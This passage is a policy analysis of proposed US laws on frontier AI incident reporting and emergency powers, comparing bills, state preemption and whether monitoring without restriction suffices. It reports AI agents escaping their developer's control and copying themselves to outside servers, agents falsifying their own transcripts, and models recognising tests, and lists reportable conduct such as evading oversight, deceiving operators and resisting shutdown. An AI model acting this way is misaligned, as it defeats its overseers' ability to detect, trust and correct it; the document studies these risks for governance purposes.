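The administration might be able to legally require reporting without new legislation by using the Defense Production Act, as Biden did. Such an order could use the federal definition of a control incident to specify when companies must report. The task force was still conducting its review in early December, and the review reportedly covers how companies report incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Its 120 days, counted from the October meeting,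 end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Defense Department's report is due.

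## Bills before the US Congress

Congress could give a federal agency a clear legal right to be told when a model escapes its developer's control. Members proposed several bills to do this in 2026, and most would also let officials stop a model. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

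| Bill | Main sponsors | Strongest power over a model | Effect on state law | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (Republican) | None | No override, but states could not use the reports against a developer | Introduced in June |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Emergency suspension | Blocks new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Introduced in July and sent to committee |
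| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Blocking dangerous models | Stronger state laws stand | Proposed without Obernolte |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (Democrat) | Shutdown order | No override reported | Announced in July |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Ban on deployment if the developer refuses testing | No apparent override | Introduced in September 2025 |
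| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Approval before release | Stronger state laws stand | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Binding safety standards and limits on capability growth | Stronger state laws stand | Discussion draft |

### A bill for reports alone

The narrowest bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The act would give the secretary of commerce 180 days to set thresholds and designate the models and developers it covers. The thresholds could depend on what a model can do instead of the computing power used to train it.

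A covered developer would have seven days to tell the secretary once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these had occurred:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's own attempt to copy them out
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
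- evidence that a model can, unprompted, automate or greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety
- a near miss that only luck prevented, such as a user getting help with a weapon but lacking the skill to build it

None of these requires harm to occur, and a blocked escape attempt counts. The bill's exception for safety tests is also narrower than SB 53's. A developer would have to report behaviour that a test was designed to provoke unless the test was the sole cause, the model was not in ordinary use, and the behaviour did not suggest that the model would do the same in ordinary use.

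If OpenAI's engineers had confirmed on 27 May that isolated agents were using the internet, their report would have been due by 3 June, more than five weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. This assumes the secretary's thresholds covered the unreleased research model.

The first category could also produce a great many reports, because it sets no minimum severity. Anthropic's monitors alone flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Many of these are probably false alarms, but a developer would need to work out which ones gave it a "reasonable belief". The bill directs the secretary to avoid undue burdens, so regulations could let companies group minor events.

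Moran's bill would also require the secretary to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing.

To encourage candour, the bill would stop federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. California's attorney general could still sue over the same event, but would need evidence from another source. Officials could use a report to prevent a danger to the public, but the bill gives them no new power to stop a model, so they would have to rely on another law to do that. The bill's subpoenas and fines of up to $2 million a day enforce the reporting duty.

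### What FRONTIER would make reportable

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the state laws' four categories of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, as would "Loss of control of such model", which is that category's full wording. Deception would also be reportable without harm, as it already is in California, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

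In June, the sponsors had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft's definition also did not require harm, but left out deception. The July text restored deception to the definition.

Under the July text, a developer would have to report a criminal group's theft of model weights within 72 hours. It would probably also have to report the harmless escape in the earlier example, in which a model openly copied itself to outside servers. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could cite the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to argue that it never lost control of its agents. Removing the harm requirement leaves developers with less to judge, but they still have to decide what counts as control.

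Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could require more detail by regulation. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, and could sue developers that failed to file them. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could be fined $30 million. In California, the maximum for the same violation is $1 million.

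### The register and the audit market

FRONTIER sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Incident and transparency reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, internal-use summaries, registration |
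| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Counting spending as well as revenue does not close the gap in California's revenue test. A developer must pass both thresholds, so a laboratory with almost no sales would still have only the lightest duties, however much it spent.

Large developers would have to file a yearly disclosure statement like the one in Illinois's law, and the under secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The list would not name their models or include any information about risk.

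The verifiers for very large developers would check whether a company had followed its own rules and judge whether its safeguards were adequate, including for models in internal use. They would report at least every six months. The standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could permit a lot of danger. For example, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 billion, so a model with that risk might pass if it were expected to bring $100 billion in benefits.

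In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the idea of a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold verifiers accountable mainly through their licences, which the under secretary could revoke if a verifier approved inadequate safeguards. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

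The market for licensed verifiers barely exists yet, so the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from AI companies. Congress could learn from these reports if verifiers had become too close to their clients. The under secretary would summarise incidents in a separate, anonymised yearly report, starting by January 2028.

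### From a report to an emergency order

The July text also connects reports to a power to stop a model, which the state laws do not:

1. After a critical safety incident, the under secretary could order a fresh assessment of a very large developer. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.
2. The secretary could issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. In an emergency, the secretary could do this without warning the developer.
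3. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary 30 days to hold it and reach a decision.
4. The secretary could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, renewable if the danger continued.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer received one on 1 March, the secretary would need to issue a final order by 15 April, and an order issued that day would expire on 14 July unless renewed. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

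The threshold for an order is high. The secretary must find a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines much as the state laws do. The warning signs at OpenAI in late May would probably not have justified an order, but they might have led to a new assessment if OpenAI had reported them as a loss of control.

An order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with the developer, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

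Section 8 would also become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would know the procedure in advance and have a right to a hearing and access to a court. But if the procedure proved too slow or the threshold too high, the president could not use another emergency power instead.

### What changed in the revised FRONTIER Act

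Trahan later proposed a revised version. It would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but the July text already included that power. The clearer change is that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan has said that they are still talking.

Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three they compare, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the July text, it relies on independent verifiers instead of government testers.

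Some members wanted the July bill to include more on containment. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, was seeking new language after the Hugging Face breach and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. No committee vote seems to have followed.

### Shutdown orders and compulsory testing

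Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a more direct power in a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described the bill as a response to the breach and wrote that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

The department would first have to learn about the danger. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, helped write the voluntary practices for reporting control incidents, so it might hear from companies that follow them. But a company that expected a shutdown order would have a strong reason not to volunteer a report. A power like Lieu's would therefore work better alongside a compulsory reporting duty such as Moran's. Moran's bill limits how governments may use reports, but its exception for preventing a danger probably allows them to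 be used to order a shutdown.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give the department the materials it requests. Developers could not deploy a model without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day. The department would study the likelihood of loss of control, among other dangers, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

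The ban applies to developers that refuse to cooperate, so a developer that cooperated fully could still deploy a model that did badly in the tests, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. The bill would give the government better evidence than a company's own report, but only limited power to act on it.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, whereas FRONTIER would allow release unless the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Hashim and colleagues, independent verification organisations would examine the model under MONITOR, so their findings would inform the approval decision.

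The difference between an emergency power and an approval requirement matters most when the evidence is unclear, such as when testers cannot tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised the test. An official using FRONTIER's emergency power would struggle to show that a catastrophe was impending, and the release could go ahead. An official deciding whether to approve the model could withhold approval until the developer produced better evidence. For an open-weight model, that decision would come before release, after which the weights could not be recalled.

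Developers can reasonably object that approval may be slow, and that a regulator has more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from delaying a useful one. Licensing also favours companies that can afford the process. Requiring approval before release would not by itself cover a model that its developer never intends to release, such as OpenAI's research model.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That may be true of how officials now deal with the largest companies, but testing is still formally voluntary, so a compulsory licence would be a large legal change even if daily practice changed less.

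### Government evaluators inside companies

The draft SAFE AI Act contains the strongest restrictions. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

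The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials would not have to wait for a developer to recognise and report an incident. Testing before internal use would also cover the period when OpenAI's agents escaped, although an evaluator might still miss behaviour that appears only when thousands of agents work at once.

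SAFE is also the first of these bills to address the speed of development. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could make companies set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

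Limits on resources would be easier to enforce than limits on capability. An inspector can count chips and computing time, but two tests may differ widely on how much a model has improved, and the developer may be able to influence which test people use. A company could also object that American limits would not slow a competitor in China. The draft's supporters could answer that a company's agents can attack its neighbours whatever happens in China, though the limits would still put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

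The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation without proving that anyone at the developer intended the attack. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, but it also means that an honest report could help a victim win damages from them. Moran's bill addresses that problem by keeping reports out of court. A law that combined the two approaches would need to decide how much of a report a victim could see.

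Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the president signed the act. Setting up a corps of qualified government evaluators takes time, but companies could file incident reports much sooner. Under FRONTIER's July text, a reporting channel would have opened within 180 days.

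CAISI has no permanent basis in statute. In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The dispute over state law

Developers and the White House have pressed for one national rule. In November 2025, President Trump demanded a single federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. A single standard lets companies spend less on lawyers and perhaps more on safety, and it suits models that are used across state lines.

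The Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override of state law, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

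Safety advocates objected mainly to how much state law the draft would preempt in exchange for a national standard. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued in a Roll Call story republished by ArcaMax that such a standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad.

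The sponsors narrowed the bill's override of state law in July. In FRONTIER, the override covers disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and states remain free to regulate how people and businesses use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says this addresses the earlier fears. But section 9 of the July text has no end date, whereas the ban in the June draft would have lasted three years.

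Section 9 is also unclear about which laws it would displace. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" in the three areas. If "new" means later than the federal act, SB 53 would survive. If it means additional to the federal duties, California might be unable to enforce the parts of SB 53 that go beyond them. On either reading, section 9 would probably block the wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing that California's panel recommended in November. It might not block the panel's emergency shutdown power, because that power does not fall squarely within any of the three areas.

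Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's protections for employees would probably remain in force, since section 9 concerns disclosures by developers, but the bill would not protect workers in states without similar laws.

Federal pressure can weaken state laws even if no federal law overrides them. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that threats to withhold broadband funding helped persuade Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills.

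### Blocking powers in exchange for an override

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Such a bill would give federal officials more power over models than any state has now, but states could not step in if those officials chose not to use it.

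Anthropic circulated its own draft to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the draft would let the government block the launch of a model that posed a risk of harm on roughly the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, including harm caused by a model escaping its developer's control.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A law that grants a power to block releases can have this effect if it also rules out other powers, as section 8 of FRONTIER's July text would. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after safety advocates protested, Anthropic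 said it would revise the draft.

By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes a broad override less likely, but Trump could veto a bill that lacks one. SAFE was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors was a Republican.

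## Whether monitoring without restricting development or release is adequate

Most of the reporting duties described so far let a government learn that a model is dangerous but don't let it stop the model's development or release. Whether that is adequate depends partly on how much warning there would be before a loss of control, and partly on who would act on it.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to track and forecast danger "risk evaluation" and the ability to hold development back "capability restraint". Reporting duties directly improve only risk evaluation. A government that imposes only reporting duties depends on developers to restrain themselves, or on legislators to add restraint quickly once the reports show a need.

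### The case for monitoring first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study on which SB 53 draws, called the choice between acting early and waiting for proof an "evidence dilemma". It placed loss of control among the dangers for which evidence was growing but incomplete. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months.

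They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure, outside testing and incident reports, an approach they call "trust but verify". Companies explain their own safeguards, and outsiders check the explanations. Incident reports can go to regulators that already have the authority to fix a problem, or show that no regulator has it.

Early rules also tend to last. Bommasani and colleagues point to the internet, where some early technical decisions survived even as their risks emerged. If a legislature had written detailed licensing tests in 2023, it would have designed them for chatbots, and might now be applying them to groups of agents that share what they learn.

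In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) defended SB 53 on similar grounds a year after it passed. They called the law a first step, and wanted California to obtain better incident information and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The claim that reports are the right place to start is easier to defend than the claim that they will always be enough.

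However, the argument about lasting rules applies to weak rules as well as strict ones. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so when the Hugging Face breach exposed gaps in that definition, three states had the same text to fix. A plan to monitor first and restrict later also needs a way to decide when to start restricting. SB 53 provides only a yearly review of its definitions, and the legislature can ignore that review.

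The history in the California report is also less favourable to monitoring alone than it may seem. Its examples of successful governance are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, all of which involve binding requirements. An American company, for instance, generally has to register a pesticide before selling it, not just disclose that it is poisonous. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that governments need not wait for harm before acting, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

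### Whether reporting itself costs too much

Some critics object even to reporting requirements. Days after President Trump revoked Biden's order, the White House called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and said they would stifle innovation.

The paperwork alone doesn't justify this complaint. The Commerce Department estimated that Biden's quarterly reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one employee.

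Critics have a stronger argument about duplicate reporting. From January 2027, an incident that met every definition could require reports to five offices: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the AI Office in Brussels. The deadlines and forms would differ, and the engineers preparing the reports might also be trying to contain the model. A shared form would remove much of the extra work.

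The larger drawbacks of reporting are that plaintiffs may quote a report and that a company can reduce what it has to report by testing less. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company gains nothing by testing less. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and they favour reports at regular intervals. METR and other evaluators have argued that tying a report to a release gives a company a reason to rush its assessment. None of these changes would stop a plaintiff from using a candid report; that would require a separate legal protection.

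### Where monitoring alone could fail

Engineers usually make a technology safe by using it, watching it fail and correcting the fault. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this will work for AI, because losing control of a system more capable than people would be irreversible. Monitoring before restricting therefore works only if small failures come before large ones. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this, since people regained control and learned a great deal. But new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, so a large failure may come without a smaller one first.

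Models may also hide the behaviour that a developer is supposed to report. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that models could often detect when people were testing them, and considered the effects benign at that time. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts.

The possibility that a model could fool its developer's tests is a weaker argument for restriction than it may seem, because an official who approves models before release relies on much the same tests and may be fooled too. Limits on computing power, or on how soon a developer may use a new model for research, avoid this problem because they apply regardless of the test results.

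Danger can also arise before release. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently capable model might copy itself to outside computers, manipulate its overseers or accelerate AI research beyond people's ability to supervise it, perhaps before its training had finished. She was writing about a hypothetical government-run project, but the same risks exist in a company. Her first remedy is earlier reporting, both at regular intervals and whenever a model shows a listed capability or its "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) grows by a set factor.

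The choice of factor greatly affects how often developers test. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, they would require six, three and two rounds of testing respectively. Internal danger is therefore partly a reason to monitor earlier and more often, which a government can require without restricting development or release.

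Earlier reports would not help much if the recipient could do nothing with them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and loses most of the benefit. Developers may often act without an order, as OpenAI did when it stopped its agents in July and paused some training, but a developer will do so only if it agrees that the danger is serious and can bear the consequences of stopping. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

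One of the two possible mistakes may also be worse than the other. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, and that people who stopped developing such a useful technology would be unlikely to forget about it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. Who is right depends on what happens during the halt. It is very valuable if researchers learn how to control advanced models, but it may do harm if less careful developers catch up.

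### How a warning can fail to prevent harm

A report prevents harm only if several things go right in succession. A warning sign has to occur before the harm, somebody has to detect it, the developer has to report it, and somebody has to act on the report in time. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

The system would then work 12% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show how quickly moderate weaknesses compound and how much different reforms could help. The table assumes, again arbitrarily, that a reform raises the probability that its step succeeds to 0.9.

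| Reform | Step it improves | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12% |
| Outside testing and better internal monitoring | Detection, from 0.6 to 0.9 | 18% |
| Triggers that do not require harm, and protection for those who report | Reporting, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 22% |
| Power to stop a model, with expert staff to use it | Timely action, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 22% |
| Better reporting and the power to stop a model | Reporting and timely action | 39% |
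| All of these reforms | Detection, reporting and timely action | 58% |

Even perfect reporting would only double the original figure, to 24%, because half of the reports would still produce no timely action. If the last three steps were all perfect, the chain would succeed 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, no warning comes before the harm, so only measures that apply without a warning, such as approval before training or a limit on computing power, could prevent it.

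The calculation leaves out concealment and false alarms. A model that conceals its behaviour could lower several of the probabilities at once, by producing fewer visible warnings and making them harder to detect. A government that acts on more reports will sometimes stop a safe model, and how much that matters depends on how long the mistake lasts.

In the Hugging Face case, the process failed at the third step because no law required OpenAI to report the warning signs its staff had noticed in May.

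### Reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power do not show what reporting can achieve by itself, because regulators in both industries can also restrict operation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down. An airliner also needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and a reactor needs a licence before it operates.

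Aviation offers some evidence on whether protection from penalties increases reporting. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that aviation staff could report mistakes confidentially and usually without punishment. Reports in Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so protection was not the only cause.

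The American aviation reporting system is voluntary, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The reports go to NASA, which removes names and has no power to punish pilots. The FAA started the scheme in 1975 and handed the collection of reports to NASA the next year, because people were unlikely to confide in the agency that could take away their licences. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Air traffic has also grown since the 1970s, so protection from penalties cannot explain the whole increase in reports.

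These schemes mainly protect individuals, whereas the AI laws place the duty to report on companies. A company has lawyers and shareholders to consider and may want stronger assurances than a pilot does. The FAA has a separate programme for companies, in which it usually forgoes a fine if a company promptly discloses its own violation and corrects it. The FAA can still ground an unsafe aircraft, even if the airline reported the fault itself. An AI law could likewise protect a developer from fines while leaving officials free to stop the model.

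Nuclear operators must notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of an emergency within an hour and of many other events within four or eight hours. A written report normally follows within 60 days. Because this reporting is compulsory, it provides less evidence about how protection affects reporting. The industry does show that a regulator can restrict operations before an accident happens. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

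Regulators with these powers have also hesitated to use them. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes might follow over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the aircraft. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, and the FAA grounded the type three days later.

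The NRC made a similar choice in late 2001. Its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency let the owner run it until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid as far as a thin steel lining. In both cases the regulator had a warning and the legal power to act but did not act promptly. A rule that specifies in advance which findings require a shutdown would make such delays harder.

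### Reports that trigger set powers

An intermediate position is to attach fixed consequences to the reports. Hastings-Woodhouse wants developers to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which work has to stop. For example, if a test measures how often a model can copy itself to another machine, a law might require a report at a 10% success rate, an outside test at 30% and a halt at 50%. The gap between the report and the halt would give officials time to check the first result and prepare.

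Urgent reports would also need a fast route to someone with authority. Hastings-Woodhouse models this route on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 for national security warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the existing reporting duties in Biden's order could gradually turn into restrictions.

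| What companies report at first | Next step | Possible end point |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a large training run | A safety case before training | Official approval of the training run |
| Security measures | Stricter common standards | Protection against hostile states, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Large data centres and foreign cloud customers | Anonymised reports of how chips are used | Inspections |
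| Results of the company's own safety tests | Tests by government institutes and other outsiders | Official permission to release a model |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Companies already write safety cases for nuclear power plants. For a training run, Belfield would expect a safety case to include the developer's predictions of capabilities and risks, its security arrangements and its testing plans. Approval might follow later, as it does for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. He thinks the extra burden would be small, because developers already plan such expensive runs carefully.

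Like the approval requirement in Schiff's MONITOR Act, a mandatory safety case would put the burden of proof on the developer. This could help even when nobody has detected a warning sign, because a developer that did not understand its model would struggle to show that the model was safe.

That burden also creates the main difficulty. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Officials who applied the standard strictly would approve almost nothing. Commercial pressure makes them more likely to accept weak arguments, which would let companies continue dangerously with official approval. Without clear principles for judging safety cases, regulators could also favour some companies over others.

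Westover's other main objection is that a rule blocking only dangerous models may take effect too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it had deployed anything dangerous. Belfield's proposal partly avoids the timing problem because the safety case comes before training, but at that stage the developer can only predict what the model will do.

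Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that decisions to block a model will be contested but still wants governments to have the power to block models, because otherwise companies would weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. This seems right about who should decide, but it does not make the decision easier, which is why some proposals restrict development without asking officials to judge how dangerous a model is.

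In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose combining monitoring with a restriction on development. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among research, customers and safety work, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The government would then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In one of their illustrations, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers.

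A cap of this kind would slow safe research along with dangerous research. But it fits current knowledge better than a mandatory safety case, and it would give researchers time to work out what a good safety case should contain.

### Restriction without set rules

An alarmed enough government may still restrict a model even without a fixed procedure. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to withdraw the models from everyone to comply. The government's concern came from a report by cybersecurity researchers at Amazon, according to an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

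The order is a useful example of a restriction that followed an outside report, although it concerned national security and an alleged way around the models' safeguards rather than loss of control. It apparently took effect quickly, given the Daily Sabah headline *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. It covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it affected internal use as well as customers.

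The order also shows the problems that can arise when a government acts without published criteria. An unnamed source quoted by Daily Sabah said that Anthropic had already completed the government's pre-release testing and received approval to deploy Fable 5. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that the same standard, applied to every developer, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that cybersecurity companies were among the customers who lost access. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order.

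Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became widely available, while Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations that the government had approved. An unnecessary restriction can therefore be fairly short, which supports Grace's view that the two mistakes are not equally harmful. But Anthropic and its customers could not know in advance what would trigger such an order or end it.

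Other people have asked courts to impose restrictions. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They allege unfair competition and warn that the companies' goals could lead to a permanent loss of control. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges a public nuisance and cites recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

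The suit is unlikely to succeed. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies harmed them, and the harm they claim is that they diverted money and staff from other work. A judge, without a regulator's technical staff, would have to decide which models count as new and what evidence would justify ending the halt. An order would bind only the five defendants.

Narrower requests may have a better chance. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking courts to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, a condition at least as hard to meet as a safety case. A statute could set out such conditions in more detail, and a court could then check whether officials had applied them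 properly.

### How much time restrictions gain

A restriction on development is useful mainly for the time it provides, which can be short. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's modelling at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, suggests that this delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

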